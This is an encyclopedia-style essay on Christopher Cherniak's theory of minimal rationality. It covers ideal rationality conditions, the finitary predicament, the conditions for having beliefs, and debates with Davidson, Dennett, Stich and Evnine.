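# Minimal rationality: Cherniak's account of finite agents and what it means for idealised models

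## What is an ideally rational agent, and why can no finite agent be one?

Minimal rationality is a standard of reasoning for agents with limited memory and time. The American philosopher Christopher Cherniak developed it in the 1970s and 1980s as an alternative to ideal rationality, which requires an agent to draw every useful inference, remove every inconsistency and take every appropriate action. Cherniak held that anything with beliefs and desires must be somewhat rational, but that no finite agent can be ideally rational. A theory of agents should therefore require them to do only some of what an ideally rational agent would do.

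Cherniak worked the idea out over about a decade. He read a draft of one paper at Berkeley in 1976 and completed his doctoral thesis, *Beliefs and Logical Abilities*, there in 1977. In *Minimal Rationality* (1981) he set out the main case against ideal conditions on belief, and in *Feasible Inferences* (1981) he asked which inferences an observer can expect a given agent to make. He added an account of memory in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (1983), and in 1984 he published an article on computational complexity and the acceptance of logic. His book *Minimal Rationality* (1986) shares the first article's title and includes material from the thesis. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988) he turned to software and argued that nobody could reasonably establish that a program correctly modelled a whole human mind.

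Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist, had raised the issue in economics in the 1940s and 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry, he proposed in 1955 to replace the "global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have.

### Explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires

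Cherniak starts from the everyday practice of predicting people's behaviour from what they believe and want. His example comes from the Sherlock Holmes story "A Scandal in Bohemia", in which Holmes wants to find a photograph that his opponent has hidden in a room. He waits until she is in the next room, then has Watson throw in a smoke bomb and shout "fire". She runs in and takes the photograph from its hiding place while Holmes watches. Few people would have thought of the plan, but anyone who hears it can see that it should work, without knowing anything about her neurons. She wants to keep the photograph, and she believes that fire would destroy it and that smoke means fire. Cherniak adds that pedestrians risk their lives on the same sort of prediction about drivers when they step onto a crossing.

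Holmes's prediction works only if his opponent acts sensibly, given what she believes and wants. Cherniak calls an action apparently appropriate when it is likely to satisfy the agent's desires if the agent's beliefs are true. Fetching the photograph is a blunder, because there is no fire, but it is still apparently appropriate. Cherniak found that philosophers of his day required a creature to take every apparently appropriate action before crediting it with beliefs and desires, though they usually left this requirement unstated. Taken literally, the requirement would leave Holmes with no basis for his prediction. His opponent, like everyone else, is sometimes forgetful or careless, so she would not count as having beliefs or desires.

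### The ideal conditions

The perfect agent comes in several versions, and writers often assume more than one of them at once.

The most extreme version concerns logic. An agent's belief set is all the sentences or propositions it believes at a given time. The set has deductive closure if it contains every logical consequence of its members. Suppose Ann believes that the library shuts at six on Fridays, that today is Friday, and that it is now past six but not yet midnight. If her belief set is closed, she also believes that the library has shut for the evening, which is reasonable. But she also believes that the library has shut or Napoleon was Dutch, along with every theorem of logic that her language can express, since a theorem follows from any premises. Philosophers call such an agent logically omniscient.

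The classical source is Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), which gave a formal logic of the two notions. Logicians now usually interpret such systems using possible worlds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* entry explains, an agent knows that φ when φ is true in every world the agent considers possible, given its current information. Omniscience follows almost at once. If the agent knows φ, and φ logically implies ψ, then ψ is also true in all of those worlds, so the agent knows ψ. The derivation leaves out reasoning and the time it takes, so a very hard theorem takes the agent no more effort than an easy one. Hintikka knew that people are not like this. He restricted his system to worlds that approximate the "most knowledgeable of possible worlds", which in Cherniak's view meant that it did not apply to the actual world. Hintikka also proposed two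 ways round the problem, and Jago's *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* (2006) argues that both fail.

Full consistency is a separate condition from closure, and an agent meets it if its beliefs could all be true together. Someone who believes both p and not-p is openly inconsistent. It is easier to be tacitly inconsistent, by holding a set of beliefs such as {p, if p then q, not-q}. For example, Ben believes that the meeting is on Tuesday, that if it is on Tuesday it is in the large room, and that it is not in the large room. An agent that believes every sentence meets the closure condition but is inconsistent, and an agent that believes very little can be consistent without meeting the closure condition.

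One consistency condition on preferences is transitivity, which requires an agent who prefers a to b, and b to c, to prefer a to c as well. A person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea violates it. The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that we could clearly say what would convince us that anyone had such a cycle of preferences at a single time. Cherniak thought this was false, because people often speak and act in ways that inconsistent preferences explain best. But the evidence is less one-sided than he supposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on bounded rationality cites later reassessments of experiments that reported such cycles. According to these reassessments, many of the cycles combine preferences from different moments, and it is not inconsistent for a person's preferences to change over time.

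Beliefs also come in degrees, and for these the ideal is coherence with the rules of probability. Degrees of belief must lie between 0 and 1, logical truths must get 1, and when A and B cannot both be true, the degree of belief in "A or B" must be the sum of the two. Someone who is 70 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow and 40 per cent confident that it will not is incoherent, because the figures should add up to 100. Coherence allows doubt, which may make it look milder than deductive closure, but it allows no doubt about logic or mathematics. The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated this in 1967 with a bet on a remote digit of π. Mathematics settles what the digit is, so a bettor who complied fully with the theory would have to compute it, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether anyone could amend the theory to allow for the effort of thinking,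 but he was inclined to believe that the attempt would end in paradox, though he could not prove it.

The last condition, maximising expected utility, brings preferences and probabilities together. Take an option that leads to outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and let u(x) be the value the agent puts on outcome x. The expected utility of the option is

V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

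and the ideal agent chooses an option for which V is highest. If the agent values money at its face value, an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 has V = ½(−10) + ½(20) = 5. Raise the chance of losing to two thirds and V falls to 0, so the agent prefers the even gamble. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences meet a few conditions will always choose as if it were maximising a sum of this form. The preferences must be transitive, and complete, in the sense that the agent can rank any two options. If the agent ranks Q between P and R, some gamble between P and R must be exactly as good as Q. And mixing two options with the same third one, in the same proportion, must leave their order unchanged.

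Maximising requires more than the orderliness the theorem suggests. The computer scientist Doyle (1998), in *Bounded Rationality*, explains that it presupposes complete and consistent preferences and probabilities over every possible contingency.

Cherniak's own formulation of the ideal is weaker than deductive closure. The agent must draw every sound inference that is apparently appropriate, but may skip the rest. He thought it important to show that even this requirement is far too strong.

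### The finitary predicament

Each of the examples above involves only a handful of propositions, and most people could meet the ideal in all of them except the bet on π. Cherniak argued in 1988 that much of the trouble comes from small cases like these, because theorists work out a model for a very small instance and then assume that it scales up to a whole mind. They overlook what he had called in 1981 the "finitary predicament", the fixed limits on a person's cognitive capacity and time. A Turing machine, the mathematician's abstract model of a computer, has potentially infinite memory and can run for any length of time, whereas people have limited memory and time.

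A finite agent cannot believe everything that follows from its beliefs, as deductive closure requires. Any belief has infinitely many consequences, and an agent with a finite memory, however large, can infer only finitely many of them. Most of these consequences are also too complex for a person to state in a lifetime, let alone understand.

The weaker standard needs a different argument, because a belief set may have few useful consequences. Those consequences can still be extremely hard to find. Cherniak's example was Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Many people had wanted all their lives to know whether it followed from the accepted axioms of number theory, but when Cherniak wrote in 1981, nobody had found out. An ideal agent with the same axioms and the same curiosity would have known, and would find most of mathematics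 trivial.

By 1988 Cherniak had made the stronger point that standard models of rationality require an ability no computer could have, even with unlimited memory and time. The agent must be able to determine whether any given sentence in first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some") follows from any given premises. Alonzo Church had proved half a century earlier that no algorithm can do this. Cherniak was most surprised that he could find no previous discussion of the problem.

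Cherniak said that the predicament would also apply to a creature with the resources of the whole galaxy and all the time until the heat death of the universe. Seth Lloyd later calculated, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, that the universe can have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ elementary operations on 10⁹⁰ bits in its history. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argued that the universe's accelerating expansion also limits how much information any civilisation could store and process in the future.

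An ideal agent could quickly use up such a budget. If it keeps a separate probability for every combination of answers to n yes-or-no questions, it needs a table with 2ⁿ entries. At 300 questions the table has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, more than Lloyd's number of bits. *Natural Intelligence* (2025) gives a bound 10³⁰ times higher, 10¹²⁰ bits, but this raises the limit only to just under 400 questions. Some methods store probabilities more compactly, such as Bayesian networks, which record only the direct dependencies between questions. Doyle warns that the full distributions may be too large even for these methods.

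Cherniak usually stated the result without exceptions, but he allowed that a creature that was extremely conservative in acquiring beliefs might stay consistent without being a mathematical genius, presumably because it would have so little to keep consistent. Similarly, an agent with two beliefs and one desire might well draw every useful inference open to it. So deductive closure is impossible for every finite agent, while the other ideal conditions are out of reach for finite agents whose beliefs and interests are anywhere near as rich as a person's.

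Defenders of ideal models can answer that every science idealises. Economists have compared utility maximisation with the ideal gas laws, which treat molecules as dimensionless, perfectly elastic spheres. Yap's *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology* draws a similar analogy between scientific models and the omniscient knowers of epistemic logic. Cherniak thought phlogiston, the non-existent substance chemists once used to explain burning, was often a better comparison. Real gases roughly obey the ideal gas laws under ordinary conditions, but when a choice turns on a problem as hard as Goldbach's conjecture, people do no better than chance at picking the action that maximises their expected utility. The phlogiston comparison seems right for hard problems but too harsh for easy ones like the €10 gamble, and Cherniak granted that the ideal principle is valuable for certain ranges of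 problems.

### Having beliefs, reasoning well, and what people actually do

Discussions of ideal rationality often confuse three questions: what an agent must do to count as having beliefs at all, what it ought to do, and what it will in fact do. One of Cherniak's examples distinguishes them. A mathematician established some time ago that p implies q, and has used the result in other proofs. She has now proved p. She needs q to finish her current proof, but has not noticed that it follows from what she has already proved.

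Suppose a finite agent believes p, and inferring q from it would be sound, easy and useful. She ought to infer q, because Cherniak's norm for finite agents, pragmatic rationality, is to make all and only the sound inferences that are feasible and apparently useful. Whether she will infer q depends on her memory and habits of thought, and can't be determined from logic or the norm. If she fails to infer it, she surely still believes p, since nobody would deny her the belief because of one lapse.

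Anyone who treats these questions as one can end up accepting ideal rationality without having argued for it. Hintikka called it "indefensible" to believe p and not believe something that p implies. He added that this was a claim about how people ought to reason, not about what they will do. Cherniak rejected it even as a norm, because most of the consequences of a belief are useless to the person who holds it, and someone who spent her time deriving them would waste her life and probably shorten it.

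The ideal causes more serious problems when philosophers make it a condition of having any beliefs. Davidson wrote that we can attribute attitudes and beliefs only where we find "a large degree of rationality and consistency". Cherniak could agree with that, but he read Davidson as going on to rule out even a single violation of transitivity. The philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett wrote that our grounds for ascribing any beliefs to a creature weaken as we uncover its irrationality. If any departure from the ideal counts as irrationality, then every human being is irrational, and statements about what people believe are at best useful myths. Cherniak wanted it to be possible for such statements to be true, so he needed a condition on having beliefs that people can meet.

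The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on bounded rationality distinguishes description, the standard for evaluating a judgement, and advice on how to make one. Peano's axioms, for instance, are the standard for ordinary arithmetic, but they are not advice on how to teach it to children. A defender of the ideal could therefore argue that it remains the right standard even if it would be terrible advice for a finite agent. That defence does not settle how much rationality a creature needs in order to have beliefs at all.

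## How rational must something be to have beliefs at all?

In his 1986 book, Cherniak put this question bluntly: "How stupid can you be?" He argued that we can use a theory of belief to predict what believers will do only if it requires them to have some rationality, but not perfect rationality.

### The argument by elimination

The simplest theory with no rationality requirement, which Cherniak calls the assent theory, holds that an agent believes exactly those statements it would affirm. In Bertrand Russell's version, a person believes a proposition when it comes to mind with a feeling of assent. The theory is appealing partly because it makes each person the final authority on her own beliefs. But it allows any number of contradictions among them. It also does not require her to draw even the most obvious conclusion, or to act on anything she believes, apart from answering questions about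 it.

The assent theory would let Holmes predict only how his opponent would answer questions. She would say yes if someone asked her whether she wanted to keep the photograph, whether fire would destroy it and whether the house was on fire. But any action, from running for the photograph to sitting down to tea, would be consistent with his account of her beliefs, so the theory could not explain why his plan worked.

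A requirement of perfect rationality leaves him no better off, since his opponent would then have no beliefs for him to predict from.

Yet predictions of this kind work, on real pedestrian crossings as well as in fiction, so the requirement that people rely on must lie between the extremes. Cherniak's version is that an agent with a particular set of beliefs and desires would attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that those beliefs and desires make apparently appropriate. He concluded that people do use this condition and that they should, because with either alternative they would lose nearly all their power to predict one another.

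Cherniak's explanation for why philosophers had missed minimal rationality was that they correctly saw that a believer must have some rationality, but didn't notice any possibility between none and perfect rationality, so they required perfect rationality.

Cherniak offered the condition as necessary, but did not try to settle whether meeting it is enough to make a creature logically competent to have beliefs.

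### Action, inference and consistency

Cherniak derives two further conditions from the condition on action, one on inference and one on consistency. Each has an ideal counterpart.

| | Ideal condition | Minimal condition |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The agent would take every apparently appropriate action. | The agent would attempt some of these actions, but perhaps not all. |
| Inference | The agent would draw every sound inference that is apparently appropriate. | The agent would draw some of these inferences, but perhaps not all. |
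| Consistency | The agent would remove any inconsistency that arose among its beliefs. | The agent would remove some of these inconsistencies, but perhaps not all. |

Cherniak uses an example to show why a believer must be able to infer. Suppose a woman lives below a dam. She believes that if it rains the dam will break, and that it is raining. She also believes that the flood would drown her, and she wants to live. But she never draws a useful conclusion from anything she believes, so she will not conclude that the dam is going to break and has no reason to leave the house. She may still wander uphill on a whim, but not because of her beliefs about the dam. Her other supposed beliefs do not guide her actions either. She therefore fails the condition on action as well, and by Cherniak's standard she has no beliefs.

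Someone can have beliefs and still occasionally miss a useful inference. People who live below dams must sometimes watch the rain without thinking about the dam, and nobody doubts that they have beliefs. The woman in the example is different because she is incapable of useful inference in general. An agent also doesn't need to put its inferences into words. When a belief and a desire cause an action in the right way, Cherniak counts this as concluding that the action is desirable, so a child too young to talk can meet the condition.

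Making a useful inference involves choosing it and carrying it out, and Cherniak sets a minimum for each. The agent must attempt some of the sound inferences that would be useful if its beliefs were true, and it must succeed in some of these attempts. Cherniak's "heuristic imbecile" carries out inferences perfectly but chooses useless ones. From a sentence p, he deduces "p and p", then "p and p and p", and so on. Below the dam, he would deduce that it is raining and raining, but nothing that would help him escape. Every step is valid, but he has no beliefs because he never attempts a useful inference. Someone with the opposite defect would see that her life depended on whether the dam was going to break, but would be unable to put the two premises together to find out.

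Cherniak thought that choosing which inferences to make and carrying them out can overlap. It takes some deduction to see which questions are worth asking, and a long proof takes judgement about which intermediate results to try. But an agent cannot choose all its inferences by reasoning. If it first had to infer that each inference was worth making, that inference would need another before it, and so on without end. Much of the choosing must therefore happen through mechanisms that involve no reasoning. An agent may have learned these, as people learn habits of thought, or natural selection may have produced them.

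The conditions in the table are still too weak. Given enough time, a creature that moves at random will do some of the things that suit any set of beliefs and desires. It will climb the hill, as if it feared a flood, and lie down in the riverbed, as if it expected a drought. Cherniak therefore also requires "negative rationality", which means that the agent must not attempt too many actions that are inappropriate given its beliefs and desires. A similar limit applies to inferences. The conditions also cover what an agent would do if things were different. If the sky had been clear, a sensible resident would have stayed at home, but the random creature would have been just as likely to climb the hill.

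Cherniak's argument about consistency is similar. If an agent could hold any number of inconsistent beliefs, an observer could never rely on any one of them, because the agent might also hold a conflicting belief and act on that instead. Banning only open contradictions would not help, because tacitly inconsistent beliefs cause the same problem. But requiring an agent to remove every inconsistency would exclude nearly everyone, so a believer must remove only some. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* quotes his even weaker 1986 wording, that the agent "would sometimes eliminate some of them".

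### Why not ask for more?

Cherniak had three objections to the ideal conditions, and the simplest is that nobody applies them. People often say they could have worked something out if they had asked themselves the question, and nobody concludes that they lacked the relevant beliefs. Sometimes people ask the question and still can't answer it. Number theorists haven't settled Goldbach's conjecture, yet nobody denies that they accept their axioms.

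The conjecture is still open. The blog Explaining Science (2019, updated November 2026) reports that computers have confirmed it for every even number below 4 × 10¹⁸, but that nobody has proved it. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, preprint, 4 December 2026) also treats it as unproved.

A weaker statement than Goldbach's conjecture makes a clearer example, because the conjecture itself may have no proof. In 2018 someone asked on MathOverflow whether every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). Goldbach's conjecture would imply this, since a prime has one prime factor, but the reverse does not hold. Alexander Mangerel proved the statement in 2024 for all sufficiently large even numbers, assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis.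 In September 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had proved it for every even number greater than 2 without that assumption, and that the proof had passed the proof checker Lean. Astra's first write-up was two pages long. So the statement had followed from accepted axioms all along, and people who wanted to know whether it was true failed to draw the inference for eight years, even though they clearly believed the axioms throughout.

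This objection rests on ordinary practice, which a critic could call sloppy. Cherniak answers that the practice is not an accident of culture, unlike the fact that English has no one-letter word for "all". Anyone who adopted the ideal conditions would have to stop explaining human behaviour by beliefs and desires. They could refuse to predict behaviour, which Cherniak called "a sulk because of human finitude", or they could try to predict it from people's neurons or past responses to stimuli, neither of which is feasible to any great extent.

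His remaining objection is that it would be irrational for a finite creature even to try to meet the ideal. If the woman below the dam tried to draw every useful conclusion from her beliefs before doing anything else, she would drown before she finished. The same objection applies to perfect consistency, since most people usually have something better to do than search their beliefs for contradictions. This seems to be the weakest of the three objections as an argument about what it takes to have beliefs, because a creature can meet a condition without trying to, as people meet the conditions for being alive. The objection works better against the ideal as advice.

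Cherniak suspected that economists and others don't actually use the ideal to predict people, even if they might say that they do so every day and that it is close enough. In practice, they ask what a person could be expected to work out, which is already a theory of feasible inferences. The gap between the model and the agent goes unnoticed because, when a problem is too hard for the agent to find the best action, the theorist usually can't find it either. Cherniak saw no better reason to expect a whole scientific community to discover every consequence of what it accepts than to expect this of an individual, even if the community inquires indefinitely.

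### The ladder of inference conditions

Cherniak arranged the possible standards in a diagram that runs from no inferences to all inferences. The table follows the same order, and its last column shows what the woman below the dam might do at each level.

| Standard | What the agent must infer | The woman below the dam |
|---|---|---|
| Assent theory | Nothing | She says that it is raining, if someone asks. |
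| Minimal inference condition | Some of the feasible and apparently useful sound inferences | She concludes that the dam will break, but overlooks that the valley road will flood. |
| Pragmatic rationality | All of the feasible and apparently useful sound inferences | She also concludes that she should take the hill road. |
| Ideal inference condition | All apparently useful sound inferences, feasible or not | She also works out, at once, the shortest route that collects all forty of her neighbours. |
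| Deductive closure | All sound inferences, useful or not | She also concludes that the dam will break or Napoleon was Dutch. |
| No restriction | All inferences, sound or not | She also concludes that the dam will hold. |

Cherniak holds people to a stricter minimal standard of rationality for beliefs they have in mind than for beliefs stored in memory.

Cherniak makes minimal rationality the condition for having beliefs, rather than the stricter standard of pragmatic rationality. Pragmatic rationality requires only what the agent can do, but people fall short of it too, though less badly, because they are at least moderately inefficient, forgetful and careless. A woman who takes the valley road has made a bad mistake. She should have thought of the flood, and could have. But an observer who therefore denied that she believed the dam would break could no longer explain why she was in the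 car.

The two standards also have different uses. Pragmatic rationality only gives us grounds for criticism, whereas minimal rationality lets us make predictions, because somebody who believes p must at least sometimes draw the useful and feasible conclusions from it.

### How much is "some"?

The word "some" makes the minimal conditions vague. Cherniak thought this vagueness worried people because they expected every concept to resemble "bachelor" or "prime number", which each have a single test. He treated belief as a cluster concept, meaning that a believer can lack any of a large number of useful inferences, except perhaps a core of very obvious ones, but cannot lack them all.

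Cherniak also saw an advantage in vagueness, because the person who attributes beliefs is finite too. Someone who sees a guest about to sit on an antique chair needs to know only that the chair is fragile. She doesn't have time to find out what weight would break it before the guest sits down.

The philosopher Anthony Appiah raised a more serious difficulty in 1990, when he asked whether such conditions were enough to characterise agency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the worry with an agent who removes a few inconsistencies from his beliefs, but only on Tuesdays. He meets the consistency condition, though something is clearly wrong with him.

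Taken literally, the conditions are too weak. An agent who took a single appropriate action in its life would meet the requirement to take "some", but nobody could predict anything from its beliefs. The argument by elimination supports a stronger requirement, however. Cherniak needed believers to be more likely than chance to take appropriate actions, and when he defended the conditions he wrote of an agent who makes "enough" of the easier inferences. His threshold lies somewhere between no rationality and perfect rationality, and the elimination alone cannot place it more exactly.

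In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett asked how we could choose any standard of rationality short of perfection, and whether there would be one set of required inferences for earthlings and another for ten-year-old girls. Cherniak accepted that the standard varies in much this way, depending on the particular subject's psychology: how difficult she finds each inference, and which of her beliefs she is likely to recall together. Missing an inference that most people find easy counts heavily against her, while missing a very hard one counts little or not at all.

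The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this describes a typical human, and no individual is typical. Suppose q is obvious to Alice but not to most people. Cherniak's wording in 1981 suggests that Alice's own abilities set the standard for her, so failing to infer q would count against her more than it would against others. But this makes her beliefs hard to judge in practice, because an observer needs to know what she finds easy, and much of the evidence for that comes from watching her reason from her beliefs. The problem is manageable with people because we have long experience of our own species.

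### Charity and contradiction

Philosophers often express the link between belief and rationality as a principle of charity. W. V. Quine's version for translation was that "fair translation preserves logical laws". If a linguist's manual for translating an unfamiliar language has its speakers calmly asserting "it is raining and it is not raining", the linguist should suspect the manual before the speakers. Cherniak thought this principle was one source of Davidson's stricter views. Cherniak also complained that Quine often wrote as if a correct translation had to leave the speakers with no inconsistencies at all.

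We can defend a principle of charity against that complaint if we allow for how hard an inconsistency is to detect. An obvious contradiction about the weather is good evidence of a bad translation. But if a translation attributes to a community a set of axioms and a false conjecture that nobody has managed to refute, the inconsistency is hardly evidence of mistranslation, because competent people make mistakes of that kind.

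It is harder to say how much rationality Davidson requires. His demand for a large degree of consistency sets only a minimum, but elsewhere in his early papers he told interpreters to make their subjects as rational as they could. Even this need not exclude imperfect believers, because the most consistent account of a person's beliefs that fits her behaviour may still contain contradictions. Cherniak's criticism applies to Davidson only where Davidson says that it makes no sense to attribute a particular failure, such as a cycle of preferences, to someone.

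The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents an argument for that stronger position. In its example, a man called Albert believes p, which entails q, but also believes that q is false. No possible world fits his beliefs, so it is unclear what he thinks the world is like. The problem is acute for anyone who models belief with possible worlds. Since Albert's beliefs leave no worlds open, every sentence is trivially true in all the worlds they leave open, and the model implies that he believes everything.

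That seems to be a reason to change the model. Ben has inconsistent beliefs about Tuesday's meeting and the large room, but he does not think he is a teapot. An observer may be unable to predict which room he will walk to, but she can still predict that he will turn up on Tuesday, bring his notes and take the stairs if he believes the lift is broken. Cherniak made the general point that a person's finite resources explain why she misses some consequences of her beliefs, so her lapses need not make her any less intelligible.

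### Does attribution weaken as irrationality appears?

*Intentional Systems* defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. By the end of the paper, Dennett advised anyone who wanted to predict the actual behaviour of believers to stop talking about beliefs and turn to how the believers are designed to work, or to their physical make-up. Cherniak found a tension between the definition and this advice, and he blamed it on ideal rationality.

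Dennett later claimed that signs of irrationality weaken the grounds for attributing any beliefs. Cherniak replied that this is wrong above the minimal threshold. If a person fails to make an inference that would take her longer than the universe will last, this does not count against her having beliefs, provided that she makes enough of the easier ones. Dennett's claim is more plausible for easy inferences. If someone repeatedly fails to conclude that the dam will break, with both premises in front of her and her life at stake, it is reasonable to ask whether she understands the premises.

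One of Dennett's later examples is more difficult. A boy sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter, and hands back a dime and a penny, which is two cents short. He may have thought that 25 minus 12 is 11, or that a dime is worth 12 cents, or he may have picked up the wrong coin without any false belief about money. Dennett held that there might be no fact about which mistaken belief led to a slip like this. He may well be right, but the example relies on many attributions that nobody disputes: the boy believes that he is selling lemonade, that a glass costs 12 cents and that he owes the customer some change. As with Ben, the difficulty is limited to particular beliefs and gives no reason to doubt that the boy has beliefs at all.

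### Stich and the lower limit

By the 1980s psychologists had collected a good deal of evidence that people reason badly. In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985), the philosopher Stephen Stich examined an argument that seemed to rule such findings out. Its premises, as he presents them, are that anyone who attributes beliefs to a thing treats it as an intentional system, and that an intentional system is "rational through and through". If both were true, no experiment could show that people with beliefs reason badly, because the bad reasoning would show that they had no beliefs.

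Cherniak's account rejects the second premise but keeps the connection between belief and rationality. If believers need only be rational enough, psychologists can discover many, though not unlimited, errors in their reasoning. Stich agreed that philosophers had set the requirement far too high, but he was less sure about the lower limit. He was a little sceptical of the claim that attributing beliefs to something would be useless for predicting its behaviour unless it had some minimum deductive ability, though he did not press the point.

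Predicting what people will do from their beliefs requires regularity in how they reason, but errors in reasoning can be regular too. Many gamblers who see a coin land heads five times in a row expect tails next. An observer who knows this can predict how they will bet from what they believe about the previous tosses, so attributing those beliefs to them is useful even though their inference is unsound.

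A defender of Cherniak can point out that the gambler is otherwise sensible. He expects tails and wants to win, so he bets on tails. An example with no rationality at all would need someone whose every inference was unsound and whose every action frustrated his desires, all in a regular way. An observer with a good enough table of these regularities could predict what he does. But if he goes down into the riverbed, it is hard to see why she should say he believes that the dam will break, when "the river is about to dry up" fits his behaviour so much better. This supports a lower limit on rationality, but for a different reason from Cherniak's. Without some rationality, an observer might still be able to predict behaviour, but she would have no reason to assign a belief one content rather than another.

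Stich developed a different account, on which people attribute beliefs by comparing others with themselves. Roughly, when Smith says that John believes it is raining, he is saying that John is in a state similar to the one that would lead Smith to say "it is raining". Attribution becomes harder as the other creature becomes less like the speaker, whether or not it is less rational. This explains why people can easily attribute beliefs to someone who commits the gambler's fallacy. Most people feel its pull, so they recognise the state of mind behind it.

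Cherniak's account and the similarity account differ on ideal reasoners. A creature that immediately saw every useful consequence of its beliefs would be far above Cherniak's minimum, so he would readily credit it with beliefs. It would also be very unlike any person, so on the similarity account people should find its beliefs hard to describe. Neither conclusion is obviously wrong, since people would probably say that it believed the axioms of arithmetic but struggle to say what it was thinking about them.

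Dennett replied to Stich that the two methods are mostly equivalent. When Smith asks what he would believe in John's position, he generally works out what it would make sense to believe there, so his idea of what is rational guides the comparison. This is convincing for ordinary cases, but less so for errors that Smith and John share. Smith can predict those errors by imagining himself in John's place, but never by asking what John ought to think.

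The similarity account also makes belief depend on who is asking. Two different observers could disagree about whether a third creature believes something, and both be right. Cherniak wanted statements about belief to be plainly true or false, and his standard varies with the believer's psychology, not the observer's. The difference matters most with an unfamiliar creature. An observer who doesn't know which inferences it finds easy will probably start by assuming they are the ones she finds easy, as Stich's account would suggest. As she learns which inferences it makes and misses, she will get better at predicting it from its beliefs, even though it has become no more like her.

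## Which inferences must a rational agent be able to make?

Dennett's challenge in *Intentional Systems* was to say what could determine a standard of rationality short of perfection. Cherniak answered that the believer's own psychology does. His answer relies on a theory of feasible inferences, which ranks inferences by how hard a given person will find them. He thought people who attribute beliefs to one another already have a rough theory of this kind.

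Cherniak illustrated this with two valid inferences. The easy one goes from "if p then q" to "if not q then not p". For example, if the alarm rings whenever the door is open, then the door is shut whenever the alarm is silent. The hard one goes from

(∃x)(∀y)(Fx → Gy) to (∀x)Fx → (∀x)Gx.

Suppose a group of friends will all get in if one particular member has bought a ticket. It follows that they will all get in if they have all bought tickets, because then that member has bought one too. Although this proof is short, Cherniak expected people to find the first inference much easier than this one.

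The second inference is much easier to follow when it is about tickets than when it is written in symbols, so a theory of feasible inferences has to consider how a problem is presented as well as its logical form. This makes the theory harder to write down, but no more arbitrary.

However, the reply answers only part of Dennett's challenge. If psychologists ranked a hundred inferences by how often people succeed at them, we would know which ones to expect first, but not whether a believer has to make ten of them or fifty. Cherniak accepted some vagueness here, and said people generally apply the minimal conditions as a matter of probability.

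### The cluster structure

A ranking that fits human beings may not fit other creatures. In *Feasible Inferences*, Cherniak claimed that very little of it can be shown to hold for all agents a priori, without studying the creatures. He concluded that logical competence has a cluster structure with no required core, so an agent must be able to make some inferences, but no particular inference is required.

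This claim is stronger than the one in his other 1981 article. There he left open whether every believer must be capable of the most obvious inferences, such as modus ponens (inferring q from p and "if p then q").

The cluster structure allows for an agent that finds easy the inferences people find hard, and hard the ones people find easy. It could do advanced logic but be unable to infer "it is raining" from "it is raining and it is cold". Cherniak's main argument gives no obvious reason to rule this agent out, because an observer who knew which inferences it found easy could still predict what it would do.

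### Are some inferences required of everyone?

In *The Universality of Logic* (2001), Simon Evnine argued that no rational creature could be like this. He knew of few explicit attempts to answer Cherniak. One was John Biro and Kirk Ludwig's 1994 article "Are There More than Minimal A Priori Limits on Irrationality?"

Evnine lists some things that a rational creature plausibly does, and argues that nothing could do them without certain logical abilities. He does not try to define rationality, because any definition would be controversial. The creature has a location in space, beliefs, and the concepts of truth and falsity. It can grasp theories, make and understand inferences, and deliberate about what to do.

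His argument about "and" starts from theories. By a theory he means only a view about some part of the world, such as people had in the Stone Age. Suppose a hunter's theory is that deer drink at dawn and that they avoid smoke. To grasp it as one theory, the hunter must see that it includes both claims and nothing more. So he must be able to infer each claim from the theory, and the theory from the two claims together, which are the inferences that the usual rules for "and" allow.

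The argument for modus ponens is similar. To understand an inference, a creature must see that the conclusion holds if the premises do, so it needs some notion of "if" that lets it infer q from p and "if p then q". This need not be the "if" of logic textbooks, which many people find difficult.

Evnine derives "or" and "not" from deliberation. Someone choosing between two options must see that taking one excludes taking the other, which requires an "or" that means "one or the other but not both". He avoids the textbook rule that goes from p to "p or q", because psychologists have found that many people reject it even after coaching. Someone deciding whether or not to do something also needs "not". Evnine admits that this last argument comes close to assuming its conclusion.

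A creature might follow these rules with a concept that was not really "and" or "if", so he also appeals to a principle of charity. If a creature treats the rules for "and" as basic to some concept of its own, an interpreter should take that concept to be "and".

Evnine and Cherniak disagree less than they seem to, because they are discussing different creatures. Evnine grants that reasonably mature human beings are almost certainly the only known creatures that meet all his conditions. For him, understanding an inference takes some reflection on what one is doing, which a calculator lacks. Cherniak was asking about anything with beliefs, including a child too young to talk. A small child might have beliefs without yet being rational in Evnine's sense.

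But the strange logician surely does grasp theories and understand inferences, and Evnine's objection to this example is persuasive. If the logician cannot infer "it is raining" from "it is raining and it is cold", the most likely explanation is that someone has mistranslated its word for "and". According to Evnine, Cherniak held that two creatures could both have the concept of conjunction without sharing any inference that uses it. It is hard to see what would then make it the same concept.

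The argument from theories has a weak point, though, because the hunter could use both beliefs without ever joining them in a single belief. He could wait by the water at dawn and put out his fire beforehand. Evnine could reply that the hunter would not have grasped the theory as a unity. But he would still have caught his deer, and it is not obvious that rationality requires more than that.

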